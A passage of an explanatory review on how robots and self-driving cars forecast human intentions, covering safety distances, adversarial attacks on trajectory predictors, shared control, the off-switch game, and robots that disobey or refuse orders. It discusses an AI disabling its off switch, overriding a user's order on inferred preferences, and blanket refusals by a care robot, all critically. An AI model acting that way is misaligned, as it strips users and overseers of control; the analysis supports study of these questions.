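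Safety margins were smaller with the rules and the predictive controller than with the cautious car. The average time to collision fell from about 42 seconds to about 8. This exaggerates the difference, because the formula divides distance by speed and so gives very high values when the car is standing still, as the cautious one often was. When the car went first, the estimated braking needed to stay safe rose from 1.9 metres per second squared with the cautious car to 3.0 with the rules and 2.7 with the predictive controller. It also rose when the pedestrian went first, but not by a statistically significant amount.

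The predictive controller makes the car less cautious. Until the pedestrian enters the crossing area, it multiplies the minimum distance that the car must keep by the pedestrian's stated intention, so an intention of 0.1 cuts the distance to a tenth. This may be fine when people report their own intentions with a joystick, but a car on the street would have to infer them from posture and movement. The crossing predictor that Ashayer and colleagues tested missed 16% of the cases marked as crossing, even on its better dataset.

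The controller also gradually lowers its estimate of a pedestrian's intention to cross if they stand still near the road, so that the car can eventually move. This would limit how long someone could hold up a car by pretending to be about to cross, but it would also make the car less careful around someone who is slow to set off, such as a person with a walking frame. The full safety distance applies again once they enter the crossing area, but by then the car may be moving.

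Several participants weren't sure whether the car had seen them, which a display on the outside of the car could show. Sun and colleagues tested one in virtual reality that came on only when the car's forecast suggested that the pedestrian's and the car's intentions did not yet agree. Compared with a display that came on at a fixed distance, it helped people cross more efficiently and distracted them less, without making encounters less safe. The drawback is that if a display shows that the car will stop, someone bluffing to make it stop can see that the bluff has worked.

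### Misleading a predictor on purpose

A pedestrian who bluffs makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. Making the car less cautious would be a more serious attack, and someone could do this by, for example, moving in a way that leads it to expect a clear lane. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether small, physically plausible changes to a vehicle's path could mislead software that predicts where the vehicle will go next. Across three predictors and three sets of driving data, the changes increased the prediction error by more than 150%. An average error of one metre would become more than two and a half metres, most of the width of a lane. In some examples, the wrong prediction led to unsafe driving decisions.

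Developers can make predictors harder to mislead by including altered paths in the training data. Cao, Xu and colleagues reported in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that their version improved predictions by 46% on misleading paths and worsened them by only 3% on ordinary paths. Smoothing the observed path before predicting can also help, but too much smoothing could hide a real swerve.

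These attacks may not be the most likely danger on the road. An attacker has to drive close to the target car along a carefully chosen path, and anyone willing to do that could cause a crash more easily by braking hard in front of it. Software assistants are easier to reach, because an attacker anywhere in the world can send a message that suggests a false need.

The planner can also limit the damage from a false forecast. The safe-following rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety doesn't use a forecast of what the driver in front intends. If a car follows such a rule and uses forecasts only to add caution, a misleading path can't make it give up the distance it needs to stop, though an attacker may still delay it or make it brake when it shouldn't.

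## Robots that anticipate a co-worker's next move

A factory robot works beside the same few people every day, and they mostly repeat the same tasks, so they should be easier to forecast than strangers on a street. In experiments, robots that act on such forecasts have often saved time, and most people have liked working with them. Industrial safety rules, however, require a distance based on how fast the worker and the robot could close the gap between them, regardless of what the worker intends to do.

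### A robot that watches where people look

In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) built a robot arm that collected fruit for smoothies. A customer sat opposite with a menu of 12 fruits and asked for five, one at a time. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the customer looked, and a program guessed the next request from the number, length and order of the glances. The researchers had trained the program on 276 exchanges between people making sandwiches together.

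When the robot's confidence score for its guess passed 0.36, it planned a movement towards the fruit. Above 0.43, it made part of that movement, going further when the score was higher. It never picked anything up until the customer had named a fruit.

The analysis covered 24 people, who each ordered one smoothie from the anticipatory robot and one from a version that waited for the spoken request. The anticipatory robot guessed 67 of 120 requests correctly, or 56%, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

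| Robot | Average time from request to grasp |
|---|---|
| Waited for the request | 8.8 s |
| Anticipated, all requests | 6.3 s |
| Anticipated, right guess | 5.4 s |
| Anticipated, wrong guess | 7.4 s |

Even the wrong guesses saved 1.4 seconds on average. About half of them were for a fruit next to the right one, so the arm was already close, and the robot had nothing to put back. If it had picked up the fruit straight away, it would have had to return the wrong ones, which might have made it 5 seconds slower each time than a robot that waited. If a right guess still saved 3.4 seconds, guessing would then save time overall only with an accuracy above 5 / (5 + 3.4), or about 60%, and this robot's accuracy was 56%.

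Eight participants said they preferred the robot that anticipated, and two preferred the one that waited. Of those two, one found it "freaky" that the anticipating robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other had seen it start moving in the wrong direction. Another participant said the arm went towards what they were looking at before they had decided. A robot that moves that early might influence the choice it is forecasting, which would make its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

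### Learning a partner's routine

A robot can also learn from repetition. *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) tested this in a simulated factory, where a person brought cart parts to a workbench and a robot fetched the tools to join them. The robot counted how often it had needed each tool after each arrangement of parts. It then compared the expected time if it fetched a tool early with the expected time if it waited to see the next part.

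The robot worked with a simulated partner who always brought the cart's body after its floor. It waited the first four times and fetched the welder early from the fifth time on. When the partner brought the body only 70% of the time, waiting remained the better choice for 12 rounds. In another situation, the robot was holding a rivet gun and always needed a wrench next, which was on the far side of the workbench. Even after 31 identical rounds, it put the gun away but did not fetch the wrench early. A wrong trip would have wasted more time there, so the robot needed to be more certain before acting.

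The researchers then analysed data from 27 people who each built ten carts, 14 with a robot that only reacted and 13 with one that anticipated their next move. People's fastest build times were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot, but their average times were not. People in both groups spent about the same amount of time idle. The delay between a person putting down a part and the robot using its tool was about 10 seconds per cart with the anticipatory robot, compared with about 15 with the reactive one.

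The two groups' opinions of their robots differed more than their average times did. On a seven-point scale, the anticipatory robot scored 5.7 for its contribution to fluency and the reactive one 4.1. For seeming committed to the team, they scored 5.0 and 2.8. Both groups trusted their robot highly, so the anticipatory robot's wrong guesses don't seem to have reduced trust much, though these were guesses on a screen that could not hurt anyone.

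Some participants noticed the robot adapting and changed the order in which they brought parts to see what it would do. That slowed its learning. The researchers think the average times would have improved with more carts, or if people had known the robot was learning their routine.

A later experiment that used a different method of anticipation did find a significant gain in efficiency. Hoffman and Breazeal's *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice* also reports that people working with the anticipatory robot blamed and belittled themselves more. Perhaps a robot that is always ready makes its partner feel slow. If so, a factory that measured only output would miss the harm to its workers.

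### Staying out of the way

A robot can also use a forecast to avoid its co-worker. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared a standard robot with one that planned its movements around where the person was likely to reach. With the adaptive robot, people finished the task 5.6% faster and were idle 3% less, while the robot was idle 17% less. The two moved at the same time 20% more, yet stayed 15% farther apart. People also felt safer and more comfortable.

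Here the robot became both faster and more cautious. A robot that goes around a worker's arm doesn't have to stop for it, and the worker doesn't have to wait for the robot to clear the space. But these results are averages, so they don't show how close the robot came to the worker when a forecast was wrong. If the worker reaches somewhere unexpected, the detour may put the robot in the way, so it still needs a separate means of stopping in time.

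### The distance a robot has to keep

Many industrial robots use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The required distance comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

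S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it stops after another 0.4 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The worker's approach until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m |
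| S_r | The robot's movement while it reacts | 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 1² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.25 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in measuring the worker's and the robot's positions | 0.05 m |

The robot needs a total of 1.53 metres, more than half of which is due to the worker's own approach. It would need 0.99 metres at half the speed and 2.92 metres at twice the speed.

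The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, only listed this method briefly. The new edition of its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), moves the distance calculation into a normative annex, so a company must follow it to comply with the standard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the revision also ties the method more closely to requirements for how reliably safety functions must work.

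No term in the formula represents the worker's intention. The robot must keep the same distance from a worker coming to collect a part as from one about to turn down an aisle, if both approach at the same speed. The formula does contain a very short trajectory prediction, because S_h covers movement that has not happened yet. But that prediction assumes the worst case, using a limit on the worker's speed rather than a guess about her goal.

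The limit assumed for a person's speed depends on the situation. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, use 1.6 metres per second for people whose speed the system does not measure, and 2.0 once they are within half a metre. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* describes experiments that used 2 metres per second throughout. The robot can then always stop before a collision if nobody exceeds the limit. In the example above, a worker running at 3 metres per second would reach the arm while it was still moving.

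The robot's stopping time also has to be predictable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. Engineers therefore have to use the longest stopping time they have measured, and every extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to the distance the robot must keep from an approaching person.

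### Could a forecast shorten the distance?

A robot that must keep 1.5 metres away from a worker loses time when they share a bench, because it has to slow down or stop whenever she comes closer, even if she is only reaching for her own tools. A forecast that she will stay on her side would let the robot keep working.

ISO/TS 15066 already allows a robot to calculate the separation distance from the worker's measured speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, also use her acceleration. Their controller assumes that her acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and predicts how close the two will come. The robot therefore has to react sooner if she is speeding up, and can let her come closer if she is slowing down.

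Suppose the worker in the example is slowing at 2 metres per second squared. She would then cover only 0.58 metres before the robot stopped, instead of 0.88, and the required distance would fall from 1.53 to 1.23 metres. But if she stopped slowing right after the controller made that prediction, she would cover the full 0.88 metres and reach the arm as it came to rest. The error would use up the entire 0.30 metres allowed for late detection and measurement errors. Parma and colleagues rely on that allowance to absorb unexpected changes in acceleration. Their controller also updates its prediction 500 times a second, which helps the robot detect a change sooner but doesn't let it brake any harder.

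The potential gain in output is large. In about four hours of simulated work, a standard controller completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place route, while one of the new controllers completed 994. That controller strayed far from its planned path, and a second version reduced the average deviation by 63%. But only the new controllers could steer around the person, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the forecast. All the controllers also ran against the same recordings of human movement, so the simulated person couldn't react to the robot. A real worker might have stepped away from a robot that was dodging around her, or stepped into its path.

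A forecast would have to be extremely reliable to justify a shorter distance between robot and worker. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot 200 times a shift and normally stops short of it. If forecasts that she would stop were right 99.9% of the time, they would fail once every five shifts on average. For only one failure in ten years of 250 shifts each, they would have to be right 99.9998% of the time. Confirming that would take about 1.5 million approaches without a failure. Not every failure would injure her, but a company would need good evidence about how many would.

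One safer way to shorten the distance is to use the worker's measured speed and a physical limit on her acceleration. If she is standing still and cannot accelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared, she can move at most 0.45 metres before the robot in the example stops. The required distance would then be 1.10 metres, plus an allowance for a sudden reach. This calculation holds even if she changes her mind. It requires sensors reliable enough for a safety function, which Parma and colleagues say manufacturers have begun to sell.

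Another option is to make contact less harmful. Bricher and Müller's system uses cameras to locate parts of the worker's body and slows the robot to a speed at which touching the nearest part should not injure her. Because the robot doesn't have to stop completely, Bricher and Müller leave its braking distance out of the formula. The system shortened a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study rather than a certified safety system.

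Current sensors often can't tell an automated cart from a person, so the robot slows for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell them apart and shortening the robot's safety distance only for machines. This could save time wherever carts pass often, but their images show that clothing hides some of a person's heat. If the system mistook a well-covered worker for a cart, it would remove a precaution because of a wrong label, much as Uber's software did in Tempe. It seems better to shorten the distance only for carts that transmit their position, because the robot could then treat everything else as a person.

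Forecasts can also help before the robot starts work. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method that records where people usually stand around a robot, then proposes a speed and a safety distance to suit the layout. The robot still slows as someone approaches and stops if they enter the protected zone. If the forecast is wrong, for example because a new worker stands somewhere else, the robot should stop more often but be no more dangerous.

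Lasota and Shah's results suggest that forecasts can save time without letting the robot come closer to people. A robot that expects a co-worker to reach left can start with the parts on the right, so it has to stop less often. It seems best to use forecasts this way, or to keep the robot further away than the minimum-distance rule requires, because the rule then still applies in full if the forecast is wrong.

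### When a person stops acting as expected

A robot that relies on forecasts should at least detect when they stop working. Fisac and colleagues tested a method for this, called confidence-aware prediction, with a drone. When a person stops behaving as the drone's model predicts, the method lowers β, which represents confidence in the model, and the forecast spreads over a wider range of possible movements.

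In their example, a woman swerves around a coffee spill on the way to her goal. We can simplify by assuming that β has only two possible values. With the high value, she takes a direct step 90% of the time and sidesteps 2% of the time. With the low value, she does each 20% of the time. After watching her walk straight for a while, the drone assigns a 90% probability to the high value.

| What the drone observes | Probability of high β | Forecast of a direct step next |
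|---|---|---|
| She has been walking straight | 90% | 83% |
| She sidesteps once | 47% | 53% |
| She sidesteps again | 8% | 26% |
| She takes three direct steps | 89% | 82% |

A sidestep is ten times as likely under the low value as under the high one, so each sidestep cuts the odds of the high value to a tenth of what they were. After two, the drone's forecast spreads over many directions, though the drone hasn't had to work out why she swerved. The collision risk is now above the drone's 1% limit in more of the space around her, so it plans a wider path. Once she is past the coffee and walking straight again, the forecast narrows and the drone can return to a shorter route.

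The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed them in simulation with the adaptive drone and two others, one with β fixed at a low value and one with β fixed at a high value. When people had to avoid a spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. The adaptive drone also reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a place that was not on the drone's list of goals, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

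The method still reacts only after a person has done something unexpected. In the example, the drone assigns a 53% probability to a direct step even after the first sidestep. A small drone has time to correct that, but a robot beside a worker may not, because a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

Fisac and colleagues also prove that the chance of a collision stays below a chosen limit. The proof combines the forecast's probabilities with a worst-case bound on how far the drone can drift from its planned path. That bound holds as long as disturbances such as wind stay within stated limits. The rest of the guarantee depends on the model of the person, which assumes that she either stands still or walks at her recent average speed, and that she doesn't react to the drone. Lowering β widens the range of directions the model predicts she might take,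 but doesn't change her predicted speed. If she breaks into a run, she may leave the forecast area, whatever the value of β.

To run in real time, the calculation also treats the risk at the most dangerous moment of the path as the risk for the whole path. If each of ten moments carries a 1% chance of collision, the planner uses 1%, although the true total could be as high as 10%. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning compensates because the drone can change course as the risk rises. That is plausible for a drone with room to move away, but less so for a robot arm bolted to a bench.

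A factory robot could use confidence-aware prediction to choose its route and speed while still obeying the separation formula. If its confidence in its predictions (β) fell too slowly after a worker changed direction, the robot would have to stop for her, which would usually delay production by a few seconds.

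## Assistive robots: a stated order or an inferred wish

A factory robot that guesses wrong can usually keep clear of its co-worker, because the two move separately. With an assistive robot arm, the user and the software move the same arm. The user might steer it with a joystick, but a joystick can't command all the arm's movements at once, so picking up a cup takes many tedious corrections. Shared control reduces that work. The software guesses which object the user wants and combines its own plan with the user's commands to move the arm. If the guess is wrong, the arm goes somewhere the user didn't steer it.

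### Mixing the user's command with the robot's

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, study a simple way to combine the two, called policy blending:

movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P.

U is the movement the user commands, P is the movement the software would make towards the object it has guessed, and α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the software contributes. Suppose a woman steers the arm straight ahead at 10 cm per second while the software would move it left at the same speed. With α at 0.2, the arm moves ahead at 8 cm per second and left at 2. With α at 0.8, it moves ahead at 2 and left at 8, mostly in the software's direction.

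The software can raise α as it becomes more confident. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), the same two researchers measured confidence as 1 − d/D, with a minimum of zero, where d is the distance left to the guessed object and D is a fixed limit. This is easy to calculate, but a hand often passes close to one object on its way to another. If D is 40 cm and the hand passes 10 cm from a bottle while reaching for a box behind it, the software's confidence that the user wants the bottle rises to 75%.

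In one test, eight students moved their own arms to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers made the robot head for whichever object was nearer, which at first was the wrong one. Each student tried a timid mode, which never took over completely, and an aggressive mode, which took control once its confidence passed a set level.

| Task | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
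|---|---|---|
| Easy, robot guesses right | About equal | Opinions split |
| Easy, robot guesses wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, robot guesses right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Hard, robot guesses wrong | Timid | Timid |

The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower overall, on tasks that took about 28 seconds on average. But the robot guessed wrong in half of the tasks by design, and the aggressive mode might have been faster with a robot that guessed right nine times in ten. Once the students saw the robot guess wrong, they no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and they couldn't tell from the robot's movements whether it was heading for the right object. Some preferred the timid mode on easy tasks even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

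Dragan and Srinivasa think the difficulty of the task also explains why earlier studies had conflicting results. In one, aggressive help worked better, while in another, users with spinal cord injuries preferred to steer manually. Only eight students took part in the 2012 experiment, so the preferences of people who might depend on such an arm probably deserve more weight. The 2013 article concludes that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

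### Help that suits several goals at once

Policy blending usually assists with a single guessed object. On a crowded table, there may be no clear favourite until the hand has almost arrived. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, propose a method that uses the probabilities of all the possible goals. It scores each possible move by

expected cost = Σ P(goal) × cost of making the move and then finishing the task, if that is the goal.

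The name "hindsight optimisation" comes from a shortcut. For each possible goal, the software calculates the remaining cost as though the user's goal will become certain right after this move, because allowing for longer uncertainty would take too much computing.

Suppose a canteen is ahead and to the left of the robot's hand, and a cup is ahead and to the right. The table gives invented times, in seconds, to finish the task after each possible move.

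| Next move | If she wants the canteen | If she wants the cup | Expected, at 50% each | Expected, at 80% canteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Towards the canteen | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Towards the cup | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Stay put | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the two objects are equally likely, the arm moves straight ahead, which helps in both cases. It turns towards the canteen only once the canteen's probability passes 75%. A contingency planner for a self-driving car similarly looks for a first move that is safe in several futures.

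The software infers the user's goal from her commands, using a noisily rational model of her behaviour. When it chooses a move, it also penalises any departure from her command, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference. It updates its probabilities using only her commands, not the movement it adds itself. Otherwise it would count its own drift towards the canteen as evidence that she wanted to go there.

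Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimisation and once with a form of policy blending. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimisation, but they tended to like it less. When asked whether they would want to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they compared the two directly on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.9.

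Neither difference in preference was statistically significant, but the results surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that people would give up control to finish sooner. These participants knew they were faster with hindsight optimisation but felt less in control, and one disliked the sense that the arm had a mind of its own even after learning to work faster with it. Some who preferred hindsight optimisation let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the software's movements, which suggests that software can identify the right object and still take a route to it that the user dislikes.

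Several participants thought they might come to prefer hindsight optimisation with practice, but three recorded grasps per system were probably too few to show whether they would. Practice also changes how people steer, while the method assumes that users give commands as if nothing were helping them. Aronson and Short (2024) had people steer a ball on a screen to pop bubbles, and found that they noticed when the assistance changed and worked out how to adapt to it. A user who has learned that the arm drifts left might steer too far right to compensate, and the software would then overestimate how likely she is to want something on the right.

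Another option is to combine the user's input with the software's when choosing the next place to head for, instead of mixing their motor commands. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes a powered wheelchair that works this way. According to the paper, the usual techniques for shared steering make vehicles safer and more efficient largely by taking control away from the driver at critical moments, so the vehicle responds poorly in cluttered places.

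It seems best to let users choose how much help they get and change it from task to task. Someone may want the software to line up a difficult grasp but prefer to bring the cup to her mouth without its help. The time saved in these studies doesn't justify making that choice for her.

### When a robot should let a person decide

Shared control mostly affects how the arm reaches an object, but a robot could depart from its user's wishes more seriously by doing something she would have stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or press the off switch.

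Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

People do make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

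0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting for her decision is better than acting at once as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. If she errs half the time, her decision carries no information, and waiting is worth only 1, the same as tossing a coin to decide whether to act. If getting her approval also took time worth 1 to her, the limit would fall from 40% to 30%.

If a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, and asking has no drawback, the robot should wait whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The robot in the example is wrong 40% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, it should wait only if she erred less than 5% of the time. But if a bad action does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, even a robot that is 95% sure should let her decide unless she errs more than about 34% of the time.

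An overconfident robot gives people too little say. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is still 60%, but the robot estimates it at 99%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that a robot too sure of what people want will be hard to correct, and add that one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

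They also show that a robot certain of what the person wants has a reason to wait only if she is perfectly rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm that when people reason imperfectly, an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

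Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake, rather than at the fixed rate above. A user might approve a slightly bad idea almost at random but would rarely approve a disaster. Some people can't judge even serious matters, though, so a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The paper adds that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. This matters for assistive robots because a shaky hand on a joystick makes a person's commands less reliable without impairing her judgement.

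The game also leaves out other ways to learn what the person wants. Its authors acknowledge that a robot that could learn this another way might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### Acting on preferences instead of orders

In the off-switch game, the person can refuse what the robot proposes, whereas a robot given an order has to decide whether to comply. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always follows orders with one that uses past orders to infer what the person prefers and acts on that. They prove that if the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, and the robot's model of her is correct, the inferring robot does better on average, though it must sometimes disobey to do so.

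Suppose a woman who has difficulty speaking orders her morning drink by pressing one of two buttons. She wants tea on 98% of mornings and coffee on 2%, and her hand slips onto the wrong button 5% of the time. One morning she presses "coffee". By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants coffee is

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%.

A robot that acts on her inferred preference therefore brings tea every day, whichever button she presses. It is right on 98% of mornings, while an obedient robot is right on 95%. But the inferring robot never brings her coffee when she wants it.

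If she presses "coffee" again, and one slip doesn't make another more likely, the probability that she wants it rises to 88% and the robot should bring it. Better still, the robot could ask her to confirm. It would need to ask only when she pressed "coffee", on about 7% of mornings, and she could answer in a few seconds. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model can't ask questions, so the model exaggerates how often disobedience is the best choice.

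The result also depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose the woman's daughter starts visiting one morning in ten, and the woman wants coffee on those mornings. If the robot keeps no record of visitors and still assumes that she wants coffee 2% of the time, it will go on bringing tea. It will be right on about 88% of mornings, compared with 95% for the obedient robot. It could eventually revise the 2%, but until then it would treat her real orders for coffee as slips.

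Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included everything the person cared about plus some irrelevant things was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the purely obedient one. They therefore recommend including too much in the model rather than too little.

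They also studied a robot that ignores any prior belief about what the person wants and chooses the preferences that best explain her orders. It obeys her first order whenever some possible set of preferences would make that order sensible. In the example, it would bring coffee the first time she asked, because someone who wants coffee is 19 times as likely to press the coffee button as someone who wants tea. It disobeys more often as it sees more orders.

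This robot can also check whether its model is incomplete. It obeys the first few orders whatever it infers, and counts how many it would have obeyed under its model if each had been the first order. If it would have disobeyed many of them, the model is probably incomplete, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model was incomplete and did not worsen them when it was complete. Fisac and colleagues' drone has a similar safeguard, since it becomes less confident in its forecasts when a person's movements differ from them.

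All of these results come from proofs and simulated people. Milli and colleagues sensibly conclude from them that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

### Refusing an order

A robot can also decline an order without acting on a guess about what the person wants instead. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents tests for such refusals. In one example, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate loaded above the robot's rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and express worry about the danger, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate how appropriate, safe and trustworthy each response seems. The robot doesn't need to forecast the supervisor's intentions to refuse, because the crate is too heavy whatever the supervisor has in mind.

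Other refusals depend on a forecast of what someone will do. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) presents a case in which a care-home robot must decide how to respond when a resident with a mental condition requests a knife in the dining room. Suppose injuring someone is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a knife. The action threshold for refusing is then about a 0.1% chance of injury. If one request in 10,000 led to an injury, the robot should bring the knife. If the rate among residents with her diagnosis were one in 500, the robot would refuse her every time under the same rule, even though 499 of every 500 such requests would lead to no injury.

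The challenge requires a care robot to respect residents' autonomy, keep everyone safe, and suggest another solution if it can. Here it might offer a table knife too blunt to do much harm, or fetch a member of staff. Either would be better than refusing outright because of the diagnosis.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong, so their operators should not accept every refusal. The person in charge therefore needs a way to insist, especially when she is the only one at risk. She shouldn't have to insist to make a robot stop, because an order to stop rarely puts anyone in danger.

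### The moral objection

The robot that always brings tea is right more often than the obedient one, but many people would still object to it. The woman has said what she wants, and the robot gives her something else because its software calculated that she probably didn't mean it.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) helps to explain what is wrong with this. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, build on its contrast between two attitudes towards other people. In the participant stance, we reason with people, expect them to take our interests into account and resent it when they don't. In the objective stance, we see a person as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

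Marušić and White argue that we can take either stance in what we believe about people, as well as in how we treat them. Suppose your partner has betrayed your trust and promises not to do it again. You could believe or distrust the promise, or you could set it aside and estimate, from your partner's character and circumstances, a 60% chance that they will keep it. The estimate may be accurate, but you can't believe your partner while relying on it.

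Software that forecasts intentions treats an order as one more observation and combines it with a prior, often drawn from other people's behaviour. But a woman who presses "coffee" is making a decision she is entitled to make, not offering evidence about herself for someone else to assess. She may also have just changed her mind after years of drinking tea, which is when a forecast based on those years is most likely to be wrong.

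This objection still applies if the robot's forecasts improve. Marušić and White describe a listener who despises a speaker's ethnic group and thinks its members dishonest, but believes him this time because lying would be against his interests. Her belief fits the evidence, but she doesn't take his word for it. In the same way, a perfectly calibrated robot could bring the right drink every day without letting the woman's order decide what it brings.

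*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that a belief cannot wrong anyone, though it opens with examples that seem to show otherwise. In one, nearly all the catering staff at a party are non-white, and a guest asks the only non-white guest to bring a drink. The guest who asked used a prior much as a robot would, and it is easy to see why the other guest is offended. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief itself is the wrong or only what people do because of it. This makes little practical difference for robots, because the woman who ordered a drink is harmed when the robot brings the wrong one. It is also doubtful that a robot can respect or disrespect anyone. If anyone has wronged her, it is the people who designed the robot to treat her orders as one measurement among others.

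However, people often anticipate one another's needs, and usually welcome it. A host refills a guest's glass unprompted, and a friend helping with a cake passes the whisk before the cook asks for it. Nobody thinks the friend is treating the cook as an object. In Huang and Mutlu's smoothie experiment, more people preferred the robot that anticipated their requests than preferred the one that waited for them.

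The friend guesses what the cook wants before the cook speaks. If the cook then asks for a spoon, the friend puts down the whisk and passes the spoon, or gives a reason not to. This is consistent with Marušić and White's account. They hold that people who do something together should take each other's suggestions seriously and be ready to answer them, which someone can do while also guessing what the other will need. They also accept that the objective stance is sometimes appropriate. The objection therefore applies strongly to a robot that overrides an order, but only weakly to one that prepares for an order and then follows it, as Huang and Mutlu's did.

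The objection is also weak when a forecast only makes the agent more cautious. A pedestrian at the kerb has given the car no instruction, and there is no time to ask for one. Few people would feel insulted if a car slowed down in case they crossed.

Assistive robots raise a further difficulty because a joystick or button may not transmit what the user meant. A robot that works out which button she was trying to press helps her get what she asked for, but one that decides she would be happier with tea overrides her choice. The same calculation can do both, as in the tea example, where the robot combined how often her hand slips with her past habits. A designer could separate the two by having the robot use habits only to decide when to ask for confirmation, and then follow the user's answer. Waymo's school-bus recall introduced a similar ranking, in which a signal to wait takes priority over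 a forecast that the bus driver wants to leave.

### Widening a person's options

A robot may be able to help without guessing what anyone wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that it should instead increase a person's ability to control their surroundings. They measure this with a quantity called empowerment, which is higher when a person's actions can bring about more distinguishable outcomes. If each outcome follows with certainty from some choice of actions, empowerment is

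log₂(number of different outcomes the person can bring about).

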